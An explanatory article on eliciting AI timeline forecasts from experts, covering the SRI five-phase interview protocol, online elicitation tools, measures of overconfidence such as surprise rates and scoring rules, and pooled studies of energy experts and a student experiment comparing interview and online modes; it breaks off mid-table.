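# Eliciting AI timeline forecasts from experts: interviews, online tools and overconfidence

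## How expert forecasts are elicited and how overconfidence is measured

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, such as the ability to do every task that human workers do. There are no past cases from which to calculate that date, so people who need a forecast usually ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning an expert's knowledge into probabilities. It grew out of decision analysis, which took shape in the 1960s, and analysts use it where data are missing or unreliable. Cruickshank (2018), in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, mentions drug companies that used it to divide research budgets and a study that used it to estimate the global burden of foodborne disease.

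The elicitation mode is how the analyst reaches the expert. The traditional mode is an interview, which can take from a few hours to several days per expert, according to Baker, Bosetti and colleagues in *Facing the experts*. An online survey is cheaper and can go out to thousands of people at once, but the worry is overconfidence. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the truth falls outside them more often than it should, and advocates of interviews think a trained interviewer can correct some of this. The direct comparisons of the two modes come from energy technology and from students, and none involved AI experts.

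### A date as a probability distribution

A full forecast of when machines will do all human work gives a probability for every possible arrival date. A single answer such as "2040" leaves out most of what a planner needs, including how likely the expert thinks 2030 or 2070 is. The usual summary of a full forecast is three percentiles. The 5th, 50th (the median) and 95th percentiles are the dates by which the expert thinks the event has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of having happened. An expert who answers 2, 10 and 40 years from now therefore gives a 5% chance of arrival within 2 years and a 5% chance of a wait longer than 40. Her 90% range is 2 to 40 years.

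Arrival dates cannot fall in the past but have no upper limit, so honest answers are often skewed, with a longer range above the median than below it. The event might also never happen. An expert who gives "never" a 10% chance has no 95th percentile, so if a form requires a year there, the expert has to make one up.

Three percentiles can also fail to show the shape of an expert's distribution. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), which describes the practice of the decision analysis group at SRI International, warned that three such values will probably look consistent but may still represent the expert's judgment badly. For example, someone who thinks that current methods will either reach human level within a few years or stall for decades has a distribution with two peaks, but her three percentiles would look much like those of someone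 who is vaguely unsure about everything.

The analyst can either give a probability and ask for the year ("by when is there a 50% chance?"), which is called a fixed-probabilities question, or give a year and ask for the probability, which is called a fixed-years question. The SRI group preferred to fix the value (here, the year) and ask for the probability, because the expert then has only one event to think about at a time.

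### The five phases of the Stanford interview

The SRI group divided its interview into five phases: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. Most later protocols contain some version of them.

In the first stage, motivating, the interviewer explains why they want a distribution rather than a single number, then asks what the expert stands to gain or lose from the answer. The manual includes a lightly disguised interview with a marketing man about future sales of a machine code-named THETA. He boasts that as a salesman he beat his own estimates by 400% every year. The interviewer now knows that he habitually gives low estimates and that he wants the project to go ahead. The standard reply to worries about such motives is that a probability distribution doesn't commit anyone to anything. With an AI researcher, the same conversation would presumably have to cover their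 employer, any shares they hold in it, and any dates they have already defended in public.

Structuring means defining the quantity so precisely that a clairvoyant could give its value as one number without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1974" fails this test because the clairvoyant would need to know which wheat, on which day and at which exchange. A question about the closing price of durum wheat on a named day at a named exchange would pass. "When will we have AGI?" fails badly because "artificial general intelligence" has no agreed meaning, and it is hard to think of a short wording that would pass. The interviewer also lets the expert choose the units and asks her to list her assumptions. Experts often ignore wars, strikes and price controls, as if these were outside the scope of the question. For AI, the equivalents might be a legal moratorium or a cut in the supply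 of chips, and a forecast that excludes them without saying so will be too narrow.

In the conditioning phase, the interviewer tries to counter biases in the expert's thinking. One is anchoring, in which people start from a prominent number and adjust too little. The marketing man estimated 1,000 units a year and, when asked where the number came from, said it was a nice round number that had been in the company's plans for a while. To reduce anchoring, the interviewer can ask for other relevant numbers or for a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. The marketing man recalled that comparable products had sold anything from a tenth of the forecast to four times as much. Staël von Holstein and Matheson admitted that a reference class can be particularly hard to find for long-term forecasts, which is a problem for AI timelines. In that case, they suggest having the expert imagine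 a colleague with only general knowledge of the subject and start from that colleague's estimate.

In the technique that matters most for overconfidence, the interviewer names an extreme value, then asks the expert to suppose it has already happened and explain how. People find it fairly easy to explain an outcome once they take it as fact, and explaining it makes it feel more possible. The marketing man first put the upper limit on sales at 2,000 units. When the interviewer asked what could push sales higher, he mentioned some "wild ideas" about using the machine for inventory control. He had been counting only the accounting market. With the other markets included, he raised his high value to 3,000 and gave a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding even that. His range widened partly because he imagined extremes and partly because he corrected which markets he was counting. Later experiments on asking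 for extremes first try to isolate the effect of imagining them.

The interviewer collects probabilities only in the fourth phase, encoding, and mostly infers them from the expert's choices instead of asking for them. The main tool is a probability wheel, a disk with an orange and a blue sector of adjustable size. The expert chooses between two bets with the same prize, one on the event and one on the pointer stopping on orange. The orange share at which he is indifferent gives his probability. For sales above 1,000 units, the marketing man preferred to bet on the event when orange filled 20% of the disk and on the wheel when it filled 80%. He still preferred the event at 35%, and at 45% he said he would flip a coin. The interviewer repeats this for five to ten values in no obvious order, and never begins with the most likely one, because the expert would anchor on it. She plots the answers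 out of his sight so that he cannot adjust them to look consistent. The marketing man's answers were inconsistent, since he gave sales below 3,000 a lower probability than sales below 2,500.

The probability wheel works best between 10% and 90%, because people cannot tell small sectors apart. This makes it less useful for tail outcomes, the very early or very late arrivals. For values outside that range, including the 5th and 95th percentiles, the interviewer uses odds such as "1 in 20" instead.

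At the end of the session, the interviewer verifies the forecast by drawing the curve, explaining what it implies and asking whether the expert believes it. In one of the manual's examples, an expert forecasts the number of tanks in a country five years ahead. The expert's answers implied that a figure near 500 or near 1,100 was more likely than one near 800. This could have been a mistake, or a real belief if the tank might turn out to work either only in the desert or in the tropics as well. The interviewer can find out which only by talking to the expert. As a last check, the interviewer offers pairs of bets that should be equally attractive if the curve is right.

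SRI interviews typically took 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of them the phases before encoding took longer than the encoding. Modern interviews can spend much less time on each question. Baker, Cruickshank and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation*, used the same five phases to interview students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who forecast things like the wait for a library elevator. Their interviewer covered twenty questions in a median of 90 minutes, or about four and a half minutes per question. Findings from interviews this quick may not hold for SRI interviews, which spent longer on each question.

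### What an online tool puts in the interviewer's place

The Amherst team also built an online version with Near Zero, a non-profit that makes elicitation software for climate and energy questions. The online students saw one question per page. For most questions a panel of instructions told them which percentile to enter next, extremes before the middle, and the software drew a box-and-whisker plot from their entries, which they could then adjust directly on the screen. A comment box invited them to give reasons. Set against the five phases, the substitution looks like this:

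| Phase | Online replacement | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating | An email with a link and instructions | Any talk about the expert's own stake |
| Structuring | Wording and units that the designers fix beforehand | Someone to ask what a term means |
| Conditioning | Background facts in pop-up text; extremes before the median | Certainty that the expert read the text; follow-up questions |
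| Encoding | Number line and box-and-whisker plot | Choices between bets |
| Verifying | A live graph that the expert can adjust | Someone to point out a strange implication |

Some items in the right-hand column are small losses at most. The online students wrote meaningful comments in 94% of the boxes, which surprised the researchers. Online experts can also look things up and come back the next day, and they see their graphs change as they work, which is uncommon in interviews.

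The number line is a more serious problem. It has to start and end somewhere, and the values shown anchor people's answers, even when they can extend the line. For AI timelines, a slider that runs from today to 2100 makes 2060 look like a moderate answer. Baker and colleagues recommended first asking people for their own low and high values and then building the line around those values, as a large online survey of wind-energy experts had already done.

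A second worry is satisficing, which means giving the first acceptable answer instead of thinking the question through. Cruickshank, following the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, distinguishes a weak form, in which people settle on their first idea without considering alternatives, from a strong form, in which they skim the question and give a superficial answer. Both should be more likely when the task is hard, when motivation is low and towards the end of a long questionnaire, and online there is no interviewer present to notice.

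It is difficult to detect, though. *Facing the experts* cites two studies that compared how long people took to complete web surveys and interviews. In one, the web respondents took longer overall, and the researchers concluded that the web imposed a heavier mental load. In the other, they took less time, and the researchers concluded that they were not paying attention. Because researchers can interpret both longer and shorter times as problems with the web, response time is weak evidence on its own. The Amherst team used a better test, placing the same questions early for some students and late for others and checking whether accuracy dropped.

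Doubts about elicitation without an interviewer long predate the internet. By 1972 SRI had a computer program that offered the user two or three intervals to bet on and narrowed them until the user was indifferent between them. A sample session took 25 minutes and cost about $9. The program estimated each percentile twice as a check, and in the sample run the two answers for the highest percentile were 230 and 290. Staël von Holstein and Matheson reported that distributions from such computer interviews were almost always too narrow, and advised against them for anyone who had not already done several real interviews on similar quantities. Their claim came from practice, and they were professional interviewers themselves, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than a result.

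### Does the expert already have the answer?

The dispute over modes rests on a disagreement about what an elicitation measures. In *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975) described their task as "extracting and quantifying individual judgment". In a 1972 version, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein assumed that the expert has stable underlying knowledge of the quantity, so a bias is any gap between that knowledge and the expert's answers. In their scheme, overconfidence is a "central bias", meaning that the stated distribution is narrower than the expert's information justifies.

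The statistician Robert Winkler had taken a different view in 1967, writing that "the assessor has no built-in prior distribution which is there for the taking" (quoted by Baker and colleagues in *Facing the experts*). Instead, the questioning helps the expert build a distribution from her knowledge.

On the extraction view, the interviewer should record the expert's distribution without distorting it. Two good methods should therefore produce the same distribution, and if they disagree, at least one has distorted it. On Winkler's view, the interviewer helps form the distribution she records. It depends on which scenarios come up, in what order, and whether anyone mentions a possible moratorium. A good interviewer can therefore contribute considerations that the expert would not have reached alone, but a bad one can bias the forecast toward her own opinions through the scenarios she chooses.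 An interview and an online form could also produce different distributions without either misrepresenting the expert's views.

Some of the Amherst students changed their ranges after follow-up questions, which is consistent with both views, since the questions may have revealed a belief they already held or led them to form one. For AI timelines, Winkler's account, in which the belief forms during questioning, seems more plausible. A machine-learning researcher may have a rough sense of when human-level systems will arrive, but she is unlikely to already have a 5th percentile in mind for the automation of all human labour. The SRI interviewers' own procedure also supports this account, since much of it involves getting the expert to think of things she had not yet considered.

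### Measuring overconfidence

The most direct measure of overconfidence is the surprise rate, the share of outcomes that fall outside the stated ranges. For 90% ranges, it should be 10%. A higher rate means overconfidence, which psychologists call overprecision. In the Amherst experiment, more than half of the outcomes were surprises.

Measuring a surprise rate requires many separate outcomes, but human-level AI will arrive only once, however many experts forecast it. If they all gave the same range, their surprise rate would be either 0% or 100%. Either figure would be a poor measure of their calibration, meaning how well their stated probabilities match what happens over many questions. The rate is also easy to game. An expert who gives nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one will be surprised about 10% of the time, even though her forecasts are useless.

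Width is easier to get at. The uncertainty range divides the distance between the outer percentiles by the median:

uncertainty range = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / median

The division allows comparison between quantities of different sizes. It also makes the result depend on where the median sits. Percentiles of 2, 10 and 40 years give 3.8, while 2, 20 and 40 give 1.9, although the outer values are the same. A logarithmic version avoids this:

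logarithmic range = ln(95th percentile / 5th percentile)

Both of those forecasts have a logarithmic range of ln(20), or about 3.0. For arrival dates, either measure makes sense only when the dates are expressed as years from now. Dividing by a calendar year such as 2036 would make every forecast look very precise.

Neither formula uses the actual outcome, so the Amherst team turned to a multiple-quantile score from work by Victor Jose and Winkler. For each of the three percentiles, the distance between the stated value and the outcome is multiplied by a weight. The weight is the percentile's number (5, 50 or 95) if the event came at or after the stated value, and 100 minus that number if it came earlier. The score is the sum of the three results, and lower is better. The weights make the score strictly proper, which means that an expert gets the best expected score only by reporting the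 percentiles she believes.

Take two invented experts, whose percentiles are in years from now, and suppose that the event comes in year 4.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 2, 10, 40 | 6, 10, 15 |
| Uncertainty range | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Logarithmic range | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Points from the 5th percentile | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 95 = 190 |
| Points from the median | 6 × 50 = 300 | 6 × 50 = 300 |
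| Points from the 95th percentile | 36 × 5 = 180 | 11 × 5 = 55 |
| Score | 490 | 545 |

A and B gave the same wrong median, so they receive the same penalty for it. B loses because the event came two years before the start of her range, but A wins by only 55 points. The score adds 5 penalty points for every year of the range's width, 50 for every year between the median and the truth, and 100 for every year by which the truth lies outside the range. A's 38-year range adds 190 points. B's 9-year range adds only 45, but missing the event by two years adds another 200.

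If the event had come in year 12, A would have scored 290 and B 145. B does better for any arrival between about four and a half and sixteen and a half years from now, so one outcome cannot establish which of them is the better forecaster. The scores also depend on the units, so scores from different questions need a common scale before they can be averaged.

A wide range can still be miscalibrated. Someone who answers 15, 50 and 120 years has an uncertainty range of 2.1, far wider than B's, yet an arrival in year 4 would surprise her more than it surprised B. A narrow range may be justified if the expert knows a lot. An expert who is never surprised is also miscalibrated, because she is underconfident.

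An analyst can compute the width of experts' ranges as soon as they answer, but has to wait for the outcomes to measure calibration, which is the main difficulty with long-range questions. *Facing the experts* asked about carbon-capture technology in 2025 and acknowledges that it had no outcomes to check the answers against, so it compared widths and other features of the responses. The pooled studies of energy experts, including those that found wider ranges in interviews, also had no outcomes to check against. Wider ranges count in favour of interviews only if the experts' ranges were too narrow to begin with. That is a reasonable assumption given how often people are surprised, but the widths alone cannot confirm it.

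## Pooled studies of energy experts: wider ranges in interviews

Between 2007 and 2011, four research groups asked scientists and engineers what energy technologies would cost in 2030. Some gave interviews, and others answered by post or online. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2017) pooled 16 of these elicitations, covering 169 experts, and found that interviews produced uncertainty ranges 33% wider on average. That supports the old claim that interviewers reduce overconfidence, though less strongly than the number of experts suggests.

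### The pooled regression

The elicitations covered nuclear fission, solar panels, biofuels, bioelectricity (electricity from plant matter) and carbon capture at coal power plants. Each expert forecast the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a technology's cost. Since lower costs are better, the 10th percentile is the best case and the 90th is the worst. Nemet and colleagues converted all the answers to 2010 dollars per unit of energy, then calculated uncertainty ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile. These ranges averaged 0.87 but varied from 0.05 to 57.5.

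Nemet and colleagues compared the modes using a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Comparing the average range in each mode would be misleading because, for example, most of the remote experts were forecasting nuclear costs, and nuclear ranges tended to be wider than solar ones whatever the mode. In the regression, the mode is a dummy variable, which is 1 for an interview and 0 for post or online. The other factors are the technology, the expert's employer, whether the expert worked in the US or the EU, and the amount of public research funding the expert had to assume. Many experts answered for several funding levels or several versions of a technology, so the model also includes random effects to account for similarities among one person's answers.

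The regression predicts the logarithm of the range, so the coefficient of 0.288 on interviews means that interviewed experts gave ranges 33% wider (e^0.288 ≈ 1.33) than remote experts with the same characteristics. The p-value was 0.0001, so if interviewing made no difference and the model were right, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries.

In the Harvard group's online nuclear study, experts first read background material on costs and research budgets, then worked through modules on bias, overconfidence and what percentiles mean. One module used a well-known chart of how badly experts had judged their own uncertainty about the speed of light. The experts gave their 90th and 10th percentiles before the median, then followed six steps that asked them to imagine how the true value could fall outside their range. This process covered much of what the SRI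 interviewers did in their conditioning phase. Nemet and colleagues cite these efforts as a reason to trust their result, because interviews still produced wider ranges than online surveys.

The width of the ranges also varied with the experts' backgrounds and the technology. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than people in private firms, and Europeans gave ranges 12% narrower than Americans. The first difference is clear only in nuclear power, and the second only in biofuels, where it was 33%. The choice of experts can therefore shift average widths by about a third as much as interviewing them is estimated to. Nemet and colleagues advise against favouring Americans and academics just because their ranges are wider, and recommend a mixed group. Carbon-capture ranges were 63% wider than solar ranges, while the assumed level of research funding had no overall effect. All the factors in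 the model together explain only 23% of the variation in width.

### Best cases and worst cases

To see where the extra width came from, Nemet and colleagues ran separate regressions on the percentiles. They concluded that interviews had widened ranges by lowering the best-case cost rather than raising the worst case. They inferred that interviewers get experts to consider technological possibilities more than potential obstacles.

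Bistline (2014), in *Energy technology expert elicitations*, gives an example of what they may have in mind. He interviewed four experts about the efficiency that gas-fired power plants would reach by 2025, using a version of the SRI protocol in sessions that averaged three hours. In one session he had to reframe a question in three ways before the expert thought of injecting supercritical water into the combustor and raised his efficiency estimate. An online form with a fixed set of prompts could easily have stopped before that point. The experts also told Bistline that they were uncomfortable thinking about the tails, and that without him they would have picked one value and extrapolated the rest from it.

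Bistline's study has no remote group, however, so it cannot show that interviews do better. His only check on overconfidence was a set of warm-up questions with known answers. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should miss the truth 20% of the time, but in three of the four cases the experts' ranges missed more than twice that often. This is good evidence that the experts started out overconfident, but Bistline did not measure whether they still were at the end. He recommended research on whether remote elicitation makes overconfidence worse.

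Nemet and colleagues also mention selection as a rival explanation, since experts willing to spend time on an interview may already take a broader view of the uncertainty.

Their inference about possibilities and obstacles fits some technologies better than others. The percentages in the table below are the regression coefficients, converted in the same way as the 33%. The expert counts include nine people twice because they took part in two elicitations. The worst-case results come from the supplement to Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini's 2016 working paper, an earlier version of the same study.

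| Technology | Experts interviewed | Experts remote | Range in interviews | Best case in interviews | Worst case in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 34 | 9 | 37% wider | Lower cost | No clear difference |
| Nuclear | 16 | 55 | 58% wider | Lower cost | Higher cost |
| Bioelectricity | 20 | 7 | 8% wider (not significant) | No clear difference | Higher cost |
| Biofuels | 18 | 8 | 40% wider (p = 0.065) | Lower cost | No clear difference |
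| Carbon capture | 3 | 8 | 87% wider | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Solar power and biofuels are the only technologies for which interviewed experts gave a lower best case and an unchanged worst case. Interviewed nuclear experts gave a lower best case and a higher worst case. For bioelectricity, the only clear change was a higher worst case, which would suggest that interviewers had brought up obstacles. The carbon-capture result is the largest in the table, but it rests on three interviews. In their working paper, Nemet and colleagues called the effect on the 90th percentile "very inconsistent". The best case fell in the three technologies with the most data, but there is much less support for the claim that interviews don't change the worst case.

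Solar power and biofuels are the two technologies for which interviewed experts also gave clearly lower medians. This complicates the comparison because the uncertainty range is the gap between the best and worst cases divided by the median, so an expert who only becomes more optimistic can look less confident. Suppose an expert's percentiles for a cost are 6, 10 and 14 cents, which gives an uncertainty range of 0.8. If she becomes more optimistic and lowers all three by 3 cents, the best and worst cases are still 8 cents apart, but the uncertainty range is now 1.14, or 43% wider.

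### The earlier solar and nuclear studies

This seems to have happened with solar power, judging from an earlier study by an overlapping team. Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, pooled five solar elicitations, four of which are also in the 2017 data. The full set had 65 experts, and the main models used 39 of them. Interviewed experts gave lower values than online experts at all three percentiles, and their medians were about 60% lower. If their medians were 0.4 times as high and their relative ranges 1.37 times as wide (the 37% from the table), the gap between their best and worst cases was only about 0.55 times as large. This result is approximate because the two figures come from different models, but it suggests that interviewed solar experts gave narrower ranges in dollars.

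It is debatable whether to measure a range's width in money or as a proportion of the cost, since a 2-cent error matters more when power costs 4 cents than when it costs 20. Even on the proportional measure, the evidence that interviews produced wider ranges for solar was weak. Verdolini and colleagues found a significant difference only when they sorted research funding into low, medium and high. The difference was no longer significant when they used the actual amounts, which meant losing the Carnegie Mellon interviews. They also considered whether interviewers make experts think harder about bottlenecks, which would raise their cost estimates. Solar estimates were lower in interviews, however, and the team suggested that explaining their answers to an interviewer had led the experts to think about breakthroughs. They concluded that the effect of interviewing depends on the technology and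 the sample.

The first attempt to measure this difference for nuclear power found the opposite of the later result. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) pooled three elicitations with 67 experts and found that interviewed experts gave narrower ranges. The paper reports the difference as about 40%, which treats the coefficient of −0.398 as a percentage, but the conversion used for the later results gives 33%. The p-value was 0.06, and only about ten of the 389 sets of answers came from interviews. All of those were from Carnegie Mellon, where the experts filled in a paper questionnaire during a meeting with a researcher.

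When Anadón and colleagues gave each expert a separate baseline in the model, the estimated effect of interviews reversed, and they appeared to widen ranges. This should not count as evidence for interviews, because each expert in the data answered in only one mode. Her baseline therefore absorbs any effect of the mode on her answers, and the model cannot estimate that effect separately.

By 2017 the estimate for nuclear power had gone from 33% narrower to 58% wider. The statistical model had changed somewhat, and the interviewed group now included four experts from the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass). Two of them gave costs so high that Nemet and colleagues left them off their chart, which stops at 35 cents per kilowatt-hour. One gave a worst case of 80 cents and the other $1.65. Both must have had an uncertainty range of more than 1.2, against an average of 0.58 in the 2013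 study. There were so few interviews that these two experts could account for much of the reversal, and perhaps for the higher worst case as well. Nemet and colleagues report similar results without the UMass studies, but the check in their working paper's supplement covers median nuclear costs, not ranges.

In the nuclear study, Anadón and colleagues found that interviews had no significant effect on median costs, and the estimated effect in their main model was slightly negative. Verdolini and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the study, later wrote incorrectly that it had found higher costs in interviews.

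### Harvard against everyone else

A more basic difficulty is that no elicitation in the pool collected answers both in interviews and remotely. All the remote answers came from six studies. Harvard ran five, one for each technology, and Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM), an Italian research institute, ran the sixth, on nuclear power, using the same online tool. For solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture, all the remote answers therefore came from Harvard's studies. The dummy variable for interviews also reflects anything else that set those studies apart, such as their wording, their background material or the people they recruited.

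Some of these differences could easily affect the width of a range. Harvard asked its experts to recommend a research budget, then forecast costs under that budget and under one ten times as large. In FEEM's solar interviews, the highest budget was only twice the current one. Harvard's solar experts estimated ten components, such as the price, efficiency and lifetime of the panels, and the analysts calculated the cost of electricity from those estimates. FEEM's experts gave that cost directly. Verdolini and colleagues warned that such calculations may introduce bias, and that questions about components may make experts more conservative. They were explaining a difference between European and American experts, but the same point could explain a difference between modes equally well.

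The UMass group instead named a cost goal and asked experts for the probability of reaching it, and the analysts converted the answers into percentiles. In the terms used for AI timelines, this format is closer to a fixed-years question than to a fixed-probabilities one. All three carbon-capture interviews used it, so the 87% in the table could be due to the question format.

Pooling more experts doesn't solve this. The data cover 169 people, but the mode varies only between studies, and there were 16 of those, by four groups. The p-value of 0.0001 is calculated as if people who answered the same Harvard questionnaire were separate pieces of evidence about remote elicitation. If something in that questionnaire led to narrow ranges, it would have affected all of them. The uncertainty about the effect of mode must be much larger than the regression implies.

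Sources disagree about which experts were interviewed. Nemet and colleagues coded all the UMass studies as in-person. Bistline's survey of the same literature listed the UMass nuclear and solar elicitations as mail or online, and the biofuels and carbon capture ones as a mixture of mail, online, telephone and face-to-face. Nemet and colleagues were in a better position to know, because they got their data from the original researchers and discussed it with them at length. But if Bistline was right, the four experts who joined the interviewed nuclear group in 2017 had not been interviewed.

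The pooled studies could not test calibration either, because the forecasts were of costs in 2030. Nemet and colleagues and Verdolini and colleagues called for experiments to test their findings. The controlled experiment that followed, which used students, found no gap between the modes.

### From energy costs to AI dates

All these experts were forecasting costs, so we can only infer whether interviews would widen AI timelines in the same way. A low cost most closely corresponds to an early arrival date, because both mean the technology advanced faster than expected. If Nemet and colleagues are right about the mechanism, an interview should lead AI experts to think of more ways progress could be fast. Their 10th percentile would then move earlier, while the 90th would stay roughly where it was.

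Even if the same mechanism applies to AI timelines, the 33% increase cannot carry over. Suppose an AI expert's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 4, 12 and 40 years from now. Her uncertainty range is (40 − 4) / 12, or 3.0. If an interviewer moved her early tail as far as possible, her 10th percentile would fall to zero, meaning a 10% chance of immediate arrival. Her range would then be 40 / 12, or 3.33, which is only 11% wider.

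Changing the low end can widen the range more for energy costs than for the AI expert's dates. In the earlier example of 6, 10 and 14 cents, lowering the best case to about 3.3 cents makes the range 33% wider, and lowering it to zero makes it 75% wider. Those costs are spread evenly around the median, whereas the AI expert's dates have a long late tail that accounts for most of the range. The next table applies several changes to her forecast and adds the logarithmic range between the same outer percentiles.

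| Change | Percentiles (years from now) | Uncertainty range | Logarithmic range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 12, 40 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 10th percentile moves to 1 year | 1, 12, 40 | 3.25 (8% wider) | 3.7 (60% wider) |
| 10th percentile moves to zero | 0, 12, 40 | 3.33 (11% wider) | Infinite |
| Median moves to 9 years | 4, 9, 40 | 4.0 (33% wider) | 2.3 (unchanged) |
| 90th percentile moves to 52 years | 4, 12, 52 | 4.0 (33% wider) | 2.6 (11% wider) |

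If a study of AI experts reported uncertainty ranges 33% wider in interviews, the early tail alone could not explain the difference for someone with a forecast like this one. The interviewed experts would also need earlier medians, as in solar power, or later 90th percentiles, as in the nuclear interviews. An earlier median would mean that the interviewed experts expected faster progress, but it would not widen the gap between their early and late dates. A later 90th percentile would suggest that the interviewer had got them to think about obstacles.

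The energy studies don't show which of these to expect for AI, since the effect on the worst case varied even among five technologies in the same industry. Like solar power, AI has progressed quickly in recent years, which might make breakthroughs come to mind more easily than delays. But an interviewer who asks about moratoriums or chip shortages would prompt experts to think about delays.

The choice of measure could also hide the change that matters most. Someone deciding which precautions to have in place by next year would want to know whether an expert gives a 10% chance of arrival within one year or within four. Moving that forecast from four years to one increases the logarithmic range by 60%, but increases the uncertainty range that Nemet and colleagues used by only 8%. A comparison of elicitation modes for AI timelines would be more useful if it reported each percentile separately.

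## Direct comparisons: one pair of field studies and one controlled experiment

The pooled studies compared experts who had answered different questionnaires from different research groups. A more direct test asks the same questions in interviews and online. Erin Baker of the University of Massachusetts Amherst has led two such tests, one with carbon-capture experts and one with students. Neither found clearly wider ranges in interviews, but the student experiment also showed that an online form can easily go wrong.

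### The same carbon-capture questions in two modes

In *Facing the experts*, Baker and colleagues asked experts about the energy penalty of carbon capture, which is the energy a power plant spends capturing and compressing its carbon dioxide. They asked for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the penalty in 2025, for six capture technologies under three government policies. They were already preparing the interviews when they saw a chance to run the same questions as a web survey, so the study was not a controlled experiment.

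Fifteen experts gave interviews of 2 to 8 hours, two of them by phone. Twelve answered on the web, two of them as a team. The interviewed experts also got more preparation, including a presentation on probabilities and common biases.

To compare the widths, the team fitted a curve to each expert's percentiles and divided the curve's standard deviation by its mean. They did this for the three most mature technologies, which all the experts expected to work. The baseline for web respondents was 0.117. Interviewing changed it by −0.014 in one model and +0.007 in another that allowed for differences between individuals, neither of which was statistically significant. If interviews had widened ranges by 33%, as in the pooled studies, the change would have been about +0.04. The paper gives no standard errors, so it is hard to say how firmly the data rule out an effect of that size.

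The result also depends on dividing by the mean, because the interviewed experts expected higher penalties. The team's regressions predict these answers for absorption, one of the mature technologies, if governments fund no further research:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Width | Width divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.176 | 0.201 | 0.237 | 0.061 | 0.31 |
| Interview | 0.212 | 0.245 | 0.293 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

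The interview range is about a third wider in absolute terms but only 9% wider relative to the median. The solar studies had the reverse pattern, where the interviewed experts' lower medians made their ranges look wide in relative terms. Baker and colleagues did not test the absolute widths, and with so few experts the difference could be due to chance.

The difference of 0.04 between the medians is about as large as the improvement the experts expected from increased government research. It may have little to do with interviewing, though, because 13 of the 15 interviewed experts were chosen from the US, while ten of the 12 web respondents were European. When the team added the expert's country to the model, the effect of interviewing on the median fell from 0.044 to 0.015 and was no longer significant. That estimate is also uncertain, because the model can separate the effect of country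 from the effect of interviewing only through the few exceptions, mainly two Europeans who gave interviews and one American who answered online.

The web respondents assessed most of the technologies, whereas six of the 15 interviewed experts assessed only two. The web respondents may have been more committed, or they may have been answering carelessly. One of them later said that his numbers expressed a general opinion of the policies and were not really estimates of the energy penalty. The team could not have known this from his answers alone and learned it only by contacting all the web respondents afterwards, mostly by phone.

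### When an expert thinks it may never happen

Early in the interviews, some experts said that a technology would not be viable under some of the policies. The questions did not allow for this answer, because asking for the percentiles of an energy penalty assumes that the technology works. The interviewers therefore changed the protocol to ask first for the probability that the technology would be viable, and then for the percentiles assuming it was.

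The web survey did not ask about viability, so the team could raise it only in the follow-up conversations, where just one web respondent gave any technology a chance of failing. The interviewed experts expressed far more doubt about viability, which was the most dramatic difference between the modes, but they also had a better opportunity to express it. A web form could have asked about viability from the start if its designers had known to include the question, and the interviews were useful because they revealed that need.

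AI timelines have the same problem, because an expert may think that human-level AI will never arrive. Her full forecast then has two parts:

chance of arrival by a given year = (1 − chance of never) × chance of arrival by that year if it ever arrives

Suppose that, if AI does arrive, her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 5, 15 and 45 years from now. The table shows how her overall forecast changes as she gives "never" a higher probability, assuming a smooth (lognormal) curve through those three points.

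| Chance of never | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 years | 15 years | 45 years |
| 20% | 5.6 years | 20 years | None |
| 40% | 6.5 years | 34 years | None |

The early date barely moves, while the median more than doubles. If a form doesn't say whether to include "never", one expert may answer 15 years and another 34 even though they hold the same views. An interviewer has a good chance of noticing this when the expert says something like "if it happens at all", but an online form needs a separate question. The omission matters less to someone who only wants to know how soon AI might arrive than to someone who relies on the median.

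### A controlled experiment with students

The Amherst experiment avoided the split between Americans and Europeans by dividing students from one university between the two modes. In the spring of 2017, Baker and colleagues had 39 students complete interviews and 34 complete the online version. A graduate student who had been a high school teacher conducted all the interviews. The students forecast quantities whose outcomes the researchers could check later, such as the opening-weekend takings of *Guardians of the Galaxy Vol. 2* and the time of an elevator ride to the 23rd floor of the library.

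Only seven of the twenty questions made it into the main comparison, for reasons that matter a great deal and come up below. On those seven, the modes performed about equally well:

| | Interview | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 270 | 233 |
| Surprise rate for 90% ranges | 55% | 51% |
| Average uncertainty range | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Median time for all twenty questions | 90 minutes | 36 minutes |

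Neither the surprise rates nor the uncertainty ranges differed significantly. Both groups were badly overconfident, even though the interviewer had used the standard remedies, such as asking what could push the outcome below the student's low value.

The width result is fairly strong evidence against a large effect, at least for these students. The averages and standard deviations in the preprint imply that interviewing widened the ranges by at most about 11%, using the usual 95% margin of error. That margin is too small, because it treats several answers from one student as independent. Doubling it raises the maximum to about 27%, still below the 33% from the pooled studies.

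The surprise rates are less informative. All 503 forecasts concerned the same seven outcomes, and a film that earns more than expected surprises many people in both groups at once. The overall rates also conceal large differences between questions, which Cruickshank listed in her thesis on the experiment:

| Question | Surprise rate, interview | Surprise rate, online |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator ride | 8% | 40% |
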